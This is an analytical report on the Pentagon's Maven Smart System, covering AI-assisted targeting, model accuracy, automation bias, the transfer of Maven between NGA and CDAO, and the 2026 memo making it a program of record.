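Before MSS, much of this work was slow because people had to copy information and send it to one another. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, said in December 2022 that getting a target checked and approved by people in different places had taken days and sometimes weeks. Some of the speed therefore comes from ordinary software that moves records between screens, which would save time even if people found every target themselves.

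People make the formal decisions, but software shapes what they see. An analyst who checks only the yellow boxes will not find a launcher that the model missed. An officer may choose the first aircraft on the list without asking why it came first. The risks of such systems, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, include "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over one's own judgement, and pressure to spend less time on complex decisions.

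The Army's goals add to that pressure. Whitworth said in May 2025 that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss (Breaking Defense, 2025). If 20 people each worked on a different target, they would have 72 seconds per decision. If two of them had to examine every target, each would have 36 seconds. That may be plenty of time to dismiss a box drawn around a rock, but it is very little to decide whether a truck beside a house is a military vehicle.

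### What language models add

Computer-vision models can find launchers but cannot answer questions about them. With a language model such as Claude, an officer could ask in plain English which launchers had moved since yesterday and which artillery units could reach them. The model would search the system's data and write an answer.

Language models can also suggest what to do next. In a 2023 demonstration, Palantir showed an analyst asking an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, receiving several possible plans and starting to carry one out from the same screen. CSIS notes that the demonstration illustrated planned features. In March 2026, Palantir described MSS passing detections from drones to an AI agent, which recommended next steps. A language model used this way is closer to the decision than a detector is, but it doesn't approve a strike in either example.

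Manson says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). An anonymous NGA official described the same fivefold gain to her, so the two figures may be a single claim. "Process" could mean anything from listing a possible target to preparing a strike on it.

Manson warns that the speed is quietly eroding people's ability to cross-check. Language models make cross-checking harder. An analyst can compare a yellow detection box with the image underneath in a few seconds, but checking a model's summary of 3,000 detections would mean going back through the detections, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

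NGA is trying to link the two kinds of model. Whitworth said in spring 2025 that the agency was running at least three tests of "multimodal" AI, which can relate text to what a computer-vision model finds in an image. He expected that combining several sources would make identification faster and more complete.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about MSS comes from Probasco's 2024 study of the exercises. She writes that the corps "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She says many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

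Probasco's team worked with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which had also helped Cukor with early versions of the platform. The researchers attended the exercise in June 2023, received data from MSS, and interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. They had much better access than most outsiders, but they depended on the corps for their data, and most of their interviewees had helped build the system or worked with it.

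The study does not define "performance". It might mean the number of targets the cell handled, how long each one took, or both. Probasco does not give the two scores or describe the test, and says it would be inappropriate to publish details of a system in military use. She also does not report how often either cell chose the wrong target. The comparison is therefore evidence about staffing, but not about whether MSS made strikes more accurate or safer for civilians.

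In a later account, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in 2022 "accomplished targeting work" that had needed 2,000. This is a stronger claim than saying that the 20 demonstrated an ability to match the 2,000. CSIS dates the result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

It is also unclear whether the two figures cover the same kinds of people. The 20 were in the cell, whereas the 2,000 apparently include staff who gave support from elsewhere. MSS also needs people to label images, train and test the models, run the network and help users. If the 2003 figure includes such work and the corps's figure does not, the real saving is smaller than a hundredfold, though it could still be very large.

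AI also doesn't account for the whole difference. The 2003 staff had the computers, networks and satellites of their time, and two decades of improvements in these would have let a smaller team do the job even without object detection. A fairer test would give two similar teams the same targets and modern equipment, but give only one of them MSS. The corps may have run such a test, but there seems to be no public account of it.

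Even a perfect comparison would leave out much of what makes war difficult. An exercise has a limited number of targets, chosen in advance, and an inflatable tank in an open field is a very easy one. Real enemies hide their equipment, build decoys and jam communications. Civilians move unpredictably, and staff have to keep working for weeks while tired and perhaps under attack.

Faster targeting can also shift the delay to resupply. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply also speeds up, and planners still arrange much of it by phone, email and spreadsheet. The corps could match the 2003 cell in choosing targets but be unable to keep firing at that pace.

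Other evidence from the exercises also suggests that MSS saves time. Whitworth said in May 2025 that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. Like the fall from 743 minutes to less than one, this is an official's summary of an exercise, and the two figures may not cover the same steps. But the accounts all describe faster targeting, and the software did remove several rounds of manual copying. MSS probably made targeting much faster with far fewer people, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

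### How accurate are the models?

O'Callaghan gave figures for one test in October 2021. The AI alone achieved 44 percent precision and human analysts about 85 percent. When the AI showed the analysts where to look, they exceeded 95 percent, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The work took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320, partly because an analyst no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery.

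In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that people at the corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Maven's accuracy could fall to 30 percent if the image contained snow or cloud, or if the object was of a type new to the software.

| Date reported | What people tested | Software alone | People alone | People guided by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
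| October 2021 | Finding objects in one corps test | 44% | About 85% | More than 95% |
| February 2024 | Identifying tanks | About 60% | 84% | Not given |
| February 2024 | Images with snow or cloud, or new types of object | As low as 30% | Not given | Not given |

The 44 and 60 percent scores probably came from different tests, and neither account explains how the testers counted false alarms and missed objects, so the rise may not mean the models improved. The low score in snow is more informative because its cause is clear. Much of the military's imagery came from the Middle East, so the models had been trained on few images of tanks in winter. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, adds that the models also struggled in Ukraine with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

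The 2021 test is the best argument for using an imperfect model. A detector that is wrong more than half the time can still help if it sends a skilled analyst to the right parts of a huge image, but the analyst needs enough time to reject the mistakes. Even if 95 percent of confirmed objects were correct, every 1,000 would include 50 errors for someone to catch later. The people in the test were also presumably alert and knew they were being measured.

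Targeting may require finer identification than these tests measured. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, writes that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, but someone choosing targets may need to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90, both Russian tanks. The difference can affect whether a strike is legal and whether it might escalate a conflict. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, adds that AI models can quickly become obsolete as enemies modify or disguise their equipment.

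There seem to be no public accuracy figures newer than those from February 2024. The models may no longer be as weak, since developers have had more than two years to collect winter images and retrain them. NGA says its models detect objects "with high accuracy" but gives no percentage. When The Cipher Brief asked Whitworth about progress in spring 2025, he cited speed, saying that latency, the delay in producing detections, had improved by 80 percent in a year.

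NGA has also begun to accredit models against criteria for accuracy, reliability and security. It requires a standard "model card" that describes each model and how well it performs. By 2025 it had accredited two models, one of them from NGA Maven, according to MeriTalk, but it does not appear to have published their scores. Pierson, whose information runs to January 2026, writes that US intelligence and defense organisations still rely heavily on people to examine images. She blames institutions more than the technology, which she considers mature. But she acknowledges that the organisations lack agreed ways to handle a model's uncertainty, which gives analysts good reason to recheck the images themselves.

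## Maven's transfer between Pentagon offices, 2018 to 2025

While the 18th Airborne Corps was turning the Maven Smart System (MSS) into a targeting tool, the Pentagon had still not decided which office should own Maven. Robert Work had raised the question in 2017 without answering it, so the project stayed with the under secretary of defense for intelligence, whose office normally sets policy and supervises agencies.

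In June 2018, the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through the whole department, which made the center an obvious home for Maven. Jack Shanahan left Maven that December to become the center's first director, but Drew Cukor kept running Maven for the under secretary. The center started with other work, such as predicting when helicopters would need repairs. Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, remained outside the center's control for the next three years.

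### The plan to divide Maven

When NGA asked companies for proposals in April 2023, it cited Joint Requirements Oversight Council memorandum 065-21 and a mandate from Congress as the reasons for moving Maven's imagery work to the agency, according to Intelligence Community News' *NGA releases Maven RFP*. The memorandum's number suggests that the council issued it in 2021.

Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, then NGA's director, described the plan publicly in April 2022. Starting in the next fiscal year, his agency would deliver automatic detections to intelligence analysts and combat units. It would also supply experts to train and evaluate the models and interpret the results. Sharp wanted to bring together machine-learning specialists and imagery analysts, groups he called "sometimes siloed", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *NGA making ‘significant advances’ months into AI-focused Project Maven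 takeover* (2023).

Other parts of Maven would go to CDAO, which the Pentagon had just formed by merging the Joint AI Center with several other digital offices. Shanahan had left Maven for the center four years earlier and had since retired.

### The delay in Congress

The transfer did not begin with the fiscal year on 1 October 2022, because Congress had passed a continuing resolution instead of a full budget. A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that keeps spending at the previous year's level and generally does not pay for anything new. The previous year's budget had put Maven's money under its old owner, so the new owners had to wait.

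Margaret Palmieri, the deputy chief digital and AI officer, said on 25 October that Congress's delay in passing the budget was "really the one thing that has prevented the whole transition" of Project Maven (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Her explanation is believable, but Congress usually passes the budget late, so the Pentagon could have planned for it.

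The delay was also short, at least for NGA, which formally received its part on 23 December 2022, though its website gives the date as January 2023. Officials do not seem to have announced when CDAO finished taking over its share.

### Who received what

NGA took over the geospatial work, including the computer-vision models. CDAO paid for the MSS licenses and managed the system's text-based functions, according to CSIS. Maven had been translating and analysing captured documents for years, so those functions presumably included some of that work.

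The duties of the under secretary for intelligence are less clear. DefenseScoop reported in 2023 that oversight of Maven had "moved" to the under secretary's office, and its later coverage refers only to "certain duties". "Stayed" would be more accurate than "moved", because the office had been in charge since 2017. The under secretary supervises the defense intelligence agencies, including NGA, and so could oversee NGA's part of Maven without running it.

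NGA got the larger share of the projects, with five of the eight Maven initiatives that Katrina Manson counted in the summer of 2025. In its 2023 request, NGA also promised to follow priorities set by a governance group from several combatant commands.

### How MSS came to have two offices

MSS spanned this division because it shows detections from imagery alongside many other kinds of data. CDAO paid for it, but NGA handled system administration and support. NGA was also the "authorizing official" for MSS and its associated commercial cloud infrastructure, according to DefenseScoop. An authorizing official reviews a system's security and formally accepts the risk of running it on a government network. Users cannot get the system without that approval, even if another office has paid for it.

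The Pentagon has not explained this arrangement, but the most likely reason is that NGA had inherited the infrastructure and so was well placed to approve what ran on it. In a 2024 press release, Palantir wrote that the Maven program at NGA provided the cloud infrastructure, software and AI behind CDAO's CJADC2 work on linking sensors and weapons.

Sharp's successor, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described the relationship similarly in August 2024. He told the Defense Writers Group (2024), which hosts interviews with officials, that MSS was "kind of the graphical user interface of NGA Maven" and that his agency supplied "the overall engine".

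If European Command had wanted 500 more MSS accounts and a new language tool, CDAO would have had to find the money and Palantir would have had to supply the software. NGA's authorizing official would then have had to accept any new security risk before anyone could use the tool. If the system later ran slowly, the command might have complained to CDAO, which paid the bills, but only NGA could have fixed the problem.

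This arrangement lasted until March 2026, when Steve Feinberg ordered NGA to give up its MSS duties.

### Two programs of record

NGA Maven became a program of record on 7 November 2023. That designation did not cover MSS, a separate program that is the subject of Feinberg's 2026 order.

| | NGA Maven | MSS |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Models that detect objects in imagery, with the labelled data, testing and infrastructure behind them | Palantir's platform for viewing data and managing targets and plans |
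| Who decided on the status | NGA, after the requirements council's review | The deputy secretary of defense |
| Date | Effective 7 November 2023 | Ordered 9 March 2026, to take effect by the end of September |
| Responsible office | NGA | CDAO, which took over NGA's role in running MSS |
| Suppliers | Several, including ECS Federal | Mainly Palantir |

The 2023 status covered the model that marks objects such as trucks with yellow boxes, but not MSS, the interface where planners see those detections, rank targets and send orders to the artillery. CDAO kept paying for MSS through contracts, and six months later the Pentagon still called it a "prototype" in its contract announcement.

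NGA's statement, quoted by Defense Daily, referred only to "geospatial artificial intelligence". Breaking Defense's *Now that Maven is a program of record, NGA looks at LLMs* (2023) and Palantir's press release instead applied program-of-record status to all of Project Maven. Whitworth added to the confusion in 2024 by describing MSS as NGA Maven's interface and then referring to "this one program".

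The confusion has probably also affected user counts. In May 2025 Whitworth said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, who reached it through more than 35 tools, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). CSIS reports that MSS had more than 20,000 users that month and uses that number to estimate that it had roughly 80,000 a year later. If CSIS took the number from Whitworth's speech, its estimate for MSS is based on NGA Maven's user count.

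In 2026 DefenseScoop asked NGA how the MSS transition differed from the one in 2023. NGA referred the question to the Pentagon, where an official declined to answer, citing operations security. That is a strange reason to withhold an administrative distinction, since NGA's own announcement makes it mostly clear. Manson thought Feinberg's memo as written would change nothing for NGA Maven, though she told DefenseScoop she would be checking. The memo adds a second program of record and leaves the first in place.

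### Whitworth's change of mind

Whitworth became NGA's director on 3 June 2022, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so he inherited a transfer that others had already planned. He had spent more than 35 years in the military, much of it in targeting, and by Manson's account he suspected that Maven was not careful enough about the principles of targeting. Kraus calls him a "pointed skeptic" who was "fully sold on the project" within a few years.

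Whitworth's own account is milder and omits the concern about targeting that Manson describes. He told the Defense Writers Group that he had asked "hard questions," mainly about stewardship and return on investment, when the Maven team first briefed him as director. He wanted sound answers before the project became a program of record.

Whitworth did talk about that concern in general terms. The laws of war require armed forces to tell combatants from civilians, a principle known as distinction, and he called this one of the hardest parts of targeting. He warned that a wrong identification could lead to "some sort of apology on behalf of our nation".

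By May 2023 he was saying that NGA was "at peace now" with leading a program of record. In August 2024 he called the decision to move Maven to his agency "very smart". By May 2025 he was promoting Maven enthusiastically, and he announced that NGA had entered an "unchained phase" of adopting AI. He also said that the 18th Airborne Corps had used NGA Maven and MSS to "match and even exceed" the performance of the 2003 targeting cell, a stronger claim than Emelia Probasco's study made.

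NGA introduced safeguards under Whitworth, including an accreditation scheme for models, which he announced in August 2024. He said he would expect analysts to use an accredited model when making formal judgements about what an image shows. NGA had also tried out a training course for people who write or use geospatial AI, which requires them to sign a pledge to do so responsibly.

These measures came late and were vague in places. When Whitworth announced the accreditation scheme as a pilot, NGA had been responsible for the models for 20 months, and Central Command had already used Maven to help choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. When a reporter asked what "responsible use" meant, Whitworth talked about staying "principled" and following the laws of armed conflict, but did not give an error rate at which NGA would withdraw a model.

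The split also limited Whitworth's safeguards. He said they applied only to geospatial AI, because that was all he had authority over. They did not cover the language models in MSS, because CDAO was responsible for text functions. CDAO may have tested those models thoroughly, but an officer using MSS could see a detection checked under one office's rules next to a summary checked under another's.

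Whitworth had good reasons to change his mind, including the time savings he saw in exercises and the safeguards his agency had added. But by then he was also responsible for making Maven succeed, so his praise is weaker evidence about the software than continued doubts would have been.

### Reports without analysts

NGA's analysts traditionally study an image and write up what they find. Whitworth wanted software to do some of this work without them. In June 2025 he said NGA had adopted a standard template for "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) that "has not been touched by human hands", ExecutiveGov reported. The template tells readers that AI produced the report.

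Software can produce a simple report of this kind without a language model. If a detector counts 12 ships in a harbour where it counted nine the day before, the software can insert the numbers into a sentence template and send the result. Whitworth had said in 2024 that computer vision sometimes produced "automatic findings and text", so NGA was probably doing something similar before it adopted the label.

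In September 2025 he set a more ambitious goal. He said that by June 2026 Maven would begin using language models to send combatant commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton was to help add the models, which could combine the ship count with other detections and describe what had changed across a region.

There seems to be no public confirmation that NGA met the June deadline or abandoned the goal. Whitworth left in November 2025, and his successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, has talked about AI in broader terms. In May 2026 she promised a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization" and said she wanted every employee to be able to work well with machines, according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). In written testimony, Bredenkamp (2026) told Congress that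 analysts use Maven's detections to sort through imagery and send out intelligence faster. She was describing software that helps analysts, which NGA already had when Whitworth set his goal.

Automatic reports would help NGA keep up with the data it takes in, which Bredenkamp expects to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Whitworth said that computer vision and better record-keeping had cut the staff time needed for a product on the war in Gaza from about 600 hours to about 200. The remaining hours suggest that some products were still far from fully automated.

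Removing the analyst also removes a check. In 2024 Whitworth warned that clever adversaries would try to confuse the models, and said he trusted people with 10 to 40 years of experience to notice. If someone moored nine decoys in the harbour, an experienced analyst might see that they cast the wrong shadows. With a fully automatic report, nobody could question the count before it reached the reader, who might never look at the image. The label would carry a warning to be careful, but no error rate for such reports.

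### Why the Pentagon divided Maven, and what it cost

Whitworth argued that NGA should take the imagery work because it was the hardest part of Maven and needed an organisation large enough to support it. NGA had almost 16,000 people, large servers and networks that already moved huge image files. It also had cross-domain systems, which pass data between networks at different levels of secrecy. An MSS user may need to see a secret detection and an unclassified weather map on the same screen, and these systems allow that without leaking the secret material. The small team that had run Maven since 2017 could not easily have built all this itself.

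Even NGA had fewer resources than its size suggests. Whitworth said he implored one person who had been coding the cross-domain systems to use crosswalks, because the work was so important to Maven.

Computing power was a bigger problem. Whitworth said in August 2024 that NGA was "still stuck in kind of 2016, 2017", while the numbers of models and detections were growing quickly. If one processor takes a minute to run one model on an image, it needs 20 minutes to run 20, and a moving launcher may be gone by then. Whitworth reported much shorter delays the following spring, so NGA seems to have made progress.

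The move also required NGA's analysts to label images for the models, in a different format from the searchable records they already had to make of what they saw. Whitworth called the labelling "an additional tax on their time". Access to expert analysts was one of the main reasons for choosing NGA, but those analysts were already busy with targeting and warning. Rachel Martin, NGA's Maven director, was planning a large contract for outside labelling as early as November 2023, and NGA signed one with Enabled Intelligence nearly two years later.

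CDAO was a natural place for the rest because it worked for the whole department and was in charge of much of CJADC2. But the 2022 plan put the models in an intelligence agency and the funding for the operators' platform in another office. This ran against Cukor's long effort to get around the separation between intelligence and operations, which Manson described to Hendrix. MSS still brought intelligence and operations together on screen, which Whitworth praised, but no single office below the deputy secretary was responsible for the whole program.

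Critics have complained mostly about accountability and secrecy. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a single manager for CJADC2 would establish accountability, "which seems to have been missing", and criticised the Pentagon's lack of transparency about MSS. DefenseScoop found all three offices "largely tight-lipped" about Maven after the split. Maven's budget requests for 2020 and 2021 were public, but Kraus says its budget is now classified.

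The split also left MSS without an office to take it through the formal buying process. NGA worked through the requirements for its own part of Maven, while CDAO kept buying MSS licenses under contracts that didn't require that work. As a result, MSS had gaps in training and computing, which Probasco blames on its lack of program-of-record status. Both programs still kept growing. Whitworth said in May 2025 that NGA Maven's user base had more than quadrupled in 14 months, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the MSS contract that same month.

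Giving NGA the image models was sensible, and the shortages Whitworth described would probably have been worse almost anywhere else. Leaving MSS under two offices for more than three years is harder to defend. In 2022 there was a practical excuse, since CDAO was less than a year old and would have needed to take over or replace a classified cloud that NGA could already run. That excuse was much weaker by May 2024, when CDAO committed to a five-year MSS contract even though it still needed another agency's permission to operate the system.

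## The March 2026 memo and what program-of-record status changes

Steve Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 was meant to put the Maven Smart System (MSS) under a single chain of command for the first time since the Pentagon divided Maven in 2022. He sent the four-page memo to senior Pentagon leaders and military commanders nine days after the war with Iran began. It became public later that month, when Reuters and Bloomberg each reported on a copy they had seen. Aaj TV carried the Reuters story as *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026), and Bloomberg Government carried Bloomberg's as *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). DefenseScoop also obtained the memo and has published the most detail.

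### Feinberg's reasons

Feinberg wrote that the new status would provide "stable funding and resourcing", which MSS needed for sustained development and department-wide use. DefenseScoop reported that he wanted to turn the system "from a promising initiative into an enduring, joint, and fully supported capability".

Every combatant command already used MSS, some of them in a war, so the phrase "promising initiative" understated how established it was. Feinberg was deciding who would manage the software and how the Pentagon would pay for it, not whether the military should adopt it. Katrina Manson told DefenseScoop that much of this was already happening, but that the second Trump administration wanted to go a lot faster.

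Feinberg's other reason was CJADC2, the effort to link sensors and weapons across the services. He wanted AI-assisted decision-making to be its "cornerstone" and said the department had to change how it managed the effort.

### What he ordered

The memo lists almost two dozen tasks for officials to complete by the end of the fiscal year in September. Feinberg gave them 30 days, until 8 April, to move oversight of MSS from NGA to CDAO. A program office inside CDAO would take over system administration and support from NGA. The under secretaries for intelligence and for research and engineering would supervise the handover.

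NGA also had to give up its role as authorizing official for the security of MSS and its commercial cloud. That job went to the office of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael already supervised CDAO, which Feinberg had placed under him in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

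If European Command now wants a new language tool in MSS, the people who supply it and the people who judge whether it is safe to install both answer to Michael. This should make approval faster, but it also removes an outside check, because an official at NGA could refuse a risky tool without holding up their own boss's program. In September, Cameron Stanley, who runs CDAO, called approvals one of the "clear bottlenecks" in buying technology and said his office was testing AI to speed them up, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

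All MSS contracts were to move to the Army's existing agreement with Palantir, which has a ceiling of $10 billion. The Army would handle future purchases, and CDAO would run the program.

Feinberg left the program's permanent home undecided, much as Robert Work had in 2017. He told Michael to write a "CJADC2 Acceleration Plan" and consider whether the department needed a single manager for all its CJADC2 work, with "clear accountability for results". Michael also had to consider moving MSS into a new CJADC2 program office. CDAO would lead MSS until Feinberg approved the plan.

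The September deadline was flexible. DefenseScoop reported that Michael's office could change the timetable on Feinberg's behalf if it found that any task would harm the delivery of MSS to its users. This was sensible during a war, but it also means that the Pentagon could postpone the deadline without disclosing it.

### What the status changes

Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight told DefenseScoop that MSS was now "in as permanent a position as a program can get" within the department. The most visible change is in the budget. MSS had been funded through Mission Command Applications, a budget program that pays for command software used by the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the National Guard Bureau. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on that program in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 it requested more than $2 billion,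 and it plans to request more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026).

MSS was therefore already in the budget. The size of the request and the four years of large sums planned after it are new. Officials attributed the increase to the change from a "rapidly deployed product to program of record".

The second change concerns the military services. Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher, argues that the status is meant to get them to start organising training and maintenance. The Pentagon has a checklist for this called DOTMLPF-P, which covers doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy. If a division gets 500 MSS accounts, for example, someone has to write a course, decide which officers must take it, provide computers and a network that can run the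 software, and find a replacement when the one person who understands it moves to another post. Palantir's engineers had been doing some of this informally by sitting beside users.

Probasco's account of the services waiting for a signal is convincing in general, but the Army had already begun. An Army article of 10 March, the day after the memo, described plans to put MSS into the service's training and education (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). The Army almost certainly started work on those plans before the memo. The National Guard Bureau was already teaching classes on MSS in February. The new status may make such training more regular and better funded.

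Third, the Pentagon can plan for upkeep costs over several years instead of finding the money each time a command asks for more accounts. The budget request covers licenses, engineers to connect new data sources, and the cloud computing MSS runs on. It would also pay for a system that lets other companies build and install their own applications on MSS.

Program-of-record status won't solve the shortage of computing power by itself. James Mazol, the senior research official, said in September that computing was one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data center (Harper). The Pentagon's main answer is a separate program of government-owned data centers called AI Arsenal, for which it has requested $46 billion. If Congress rejects that request, MSS could still run slowly even with a secure budget line.

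Feinberg promised that the designation would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Budget officials wrote that the new money would "establish" such standards, which suggests that MSS did not yet have them, or had only some of them.

### The request for fiscal 2027

The figure most people quote, $2.3 billion, comes from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) and covers both MSS and the Joint Fires Network, which CSIS describes as a complementary platform for managing battles. It is part of a $58.5 billion request for AI and CJADC2, most of which is for AI Arsenal. The Overview Book labels the AI Arsenal money as a multi-year investment but does not do so for the $2.3 billion, so the $2.3 billion is best read as a one-year request.

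MSS accounts for more than $1.5 billion of the Mission Command Applications request. That is roughly ten times the Pentagon's previous annual spending through its main MSS contract, and more than that contract's entire ceiling through 2029. The increase helps explain why Feinberg wanted to use the Army's much larger agreement. Spending $1.5 billion a year on MSS through that agreement would use up three quarters of it in five years, though it is meant to last ten and serve the Army's other needs too.

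The public documents do not explain why the cost would rise so steeply. Officials wrote that the money would expand access to MSS in support of a "Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative", but a Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell DefenseScoop what that was. The number of users is part of the answer. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a House subcommittee on 14 May, raised the question of how to extend these tools to more than three million people across the department. $1.5 billion comes to $15,000 each for the 100,000 users MSS had in September, or $500 each for three million. Congress would need to know which figure is closer to the plan to judge whether the price was reasonable.

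### What Congress has done

Congress had not passed a full defense budget for fiscal 2027 by late November 2026, so it had neither granted nor refused the request.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense spending bill on 24 June by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). The draft bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) prepared for its members to amend is dated 15 November. It is not clear how much either bill would give MSS.

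The armed services committees, which authorise programs but do not fund them, moved faster. The House committee approved its version of the annual defense policy bill by 44 to 12 on 4 June, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9 on 12 June, MeriTalk reported. The full House and Senate then had to pass their versions and agree on a compromise.

In the meantime, Congress passed a continuing resolution, the same kind of stopgap that delayed Maven's transfer in 2022. The House approved it on 1 September, after the Senate (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It funds the government through 11 December (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*). As of 25 November, lawmakers still had to pass either full-year bills by the December deadline or another stopgap, according to Newsroom America's summary of a Breaking Defense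 report.

So the fiscal year in which MSS was supposed to begin receiving stable funding began with a 72-day stopgap at the old funding level. At the 2026 rate, Mission Command Applications would receive about $47 million for that period, compared with nearly $400 million if Congress had granted the full request. The gap may be smaller, since stopgap laws can include exceptions and the Pentagon has some freedom to move money. The White House was seeking exceptions for the Golden Dome missile shield and a new battleship, but it is not clear whether it sought one for MSS.

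Lawmakers may well approve most of the money, because they have been generous to defense this year. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that the House proposed authorising $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon requested for a selection of weapon programs. But a place in the five-year plan does not protect a program if the Pentagon itself changes its mind. In the same budget that raised spending on MSS, the Pentagon proposed reducing or ending funds for the E-7A radar plane and for the Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters, which the Army has flown for decades.

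### Did the Pentagon meet the deadline?

No official source has confirmed that MSS became a program of record by 30 September, or that it has done so since.

Feinberg's March memo ordered that MSS become a program of record, but the tasks that would complete the change were still to come. In his May testimony, Stanley described the transition as under way. Some reports give the impression that it happened in March. DefenseScoop wrote in May that Feinberg had "elevated" MSS to an official program of record, and Probasco called it "what is now a program".

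In early August, less than two months before the deadline, a Pentagon official said the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command-and-control software, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). One option was an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, which would combine MSS with Edge Data Mesh, another CDAO product, in a new platform that would itself be a program of record. Under that option, MSS might become part of a larger program instead of having its own.

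According to the same report, CDAO had appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury as program director for MSS. Solsbury had been a senior intelligence officer in the Middle East and had led data and technology projects elsewhere in the military. Her appointment shows that the program office existed in some form by the summer.

Mazol and Stanley discussed MSS at a conference on 22 September. Harper, reporting on the event, still described the transition as something Feinberg had directed and quoted neither man as saying it was complete. Vincent reported that a large expansion of the Marine Corps' access to MSS took effect on 1 October, the first day of the new fiscal year. This is consistent with the transition finishing on time, but the Marines had bought a license for their whole force a year earlier, before MSS had the new status.

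| Feinberg's order | Deadline | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Move oversight of MSS from NGA to CDAO | 8 April | CSIS describes the move as having happened, and CDAO had a program director by August |
| Move security authorisation to research and engineering | End of September | No confirmation |
| Move all MSS contracts to the Army agreement | End of September | The Army placed some MSS orders under the agreement from January, but nobody has confirmed that the rest have moved |
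| Plan the future management of CJADC2 | For Feinberg's immediate review | Officials floated a new program office but have announced no decision |
| Make MSS a program of record | End of September | The budget request assumes it, but no official has announced it |

The Pentagon probably completed much of this work, since it had strong reasons to and moving responsibilities between offices does not depend on Congress. Officials may also have finished the paperwork and seen no need to announce it, as they have announced very little about MSS. But the August statement suggests that, shortly before the deadline, the Pentagon still had not settled the basic question of what the program would consist of.

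### The new name

On 13 November, six weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office to comply with an order President Trump had issued in September. The order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and job titles.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that are much more capable than people. The order did not mark the arrival of such a system, and the detectors and language models in MSS were the same on 14 November as on 12 November. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The order also does not change existing law on AI, which would take an act of Congress.

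The announcement carried by Newsroom America said existing programs would continue "uninterrupted" and listed MSS among those the office supports. It called MSS a "digital program", not a program of record, though the wording of a press release is weak evidence of formal status. Stanley said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes".

The website redesign that came with the new name made it harder to find out who runs MSS. In mid-2026 CDAO listed Solsbury on its leadership page along with several other program directors and deputies. By late November the page named only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury was no longer program director and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would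 not confirm who the program director was.

If the source is right, MSS lost its director within about four months after her appointment was announced, during the transition she was supposed to lead. Feinberg had promised "clear lines of accountability". Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI start-up, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

### Will the status slow MSS down?

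Probasco thinks MSS grew quickly because it had so little structure, and she worries that the new status could "squash the innovation" that made it popular. She also thinks the designation was not strictly necessary, since its main use was to push the services to act.

Stanley has made a similar criticism of programs of record. He told Congress in May that they "are built for scale – but they are not built for speed", and that before Maven they had too often delivered technology that was obsolete on arrival. To avoid this, his office, CDAO, launched seven "pace-setting projects" outside the traditional system, modelled partly on the original Project Maven. It did so while moving Maven, its most successful product, into that system.

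In the exercises at Fort Bragg, developers could act on soldiers' complaints within about 90 days. If a panel in Washington had to approve each change to a written requirement, the same process could take a year, and users would soon stop complaining.

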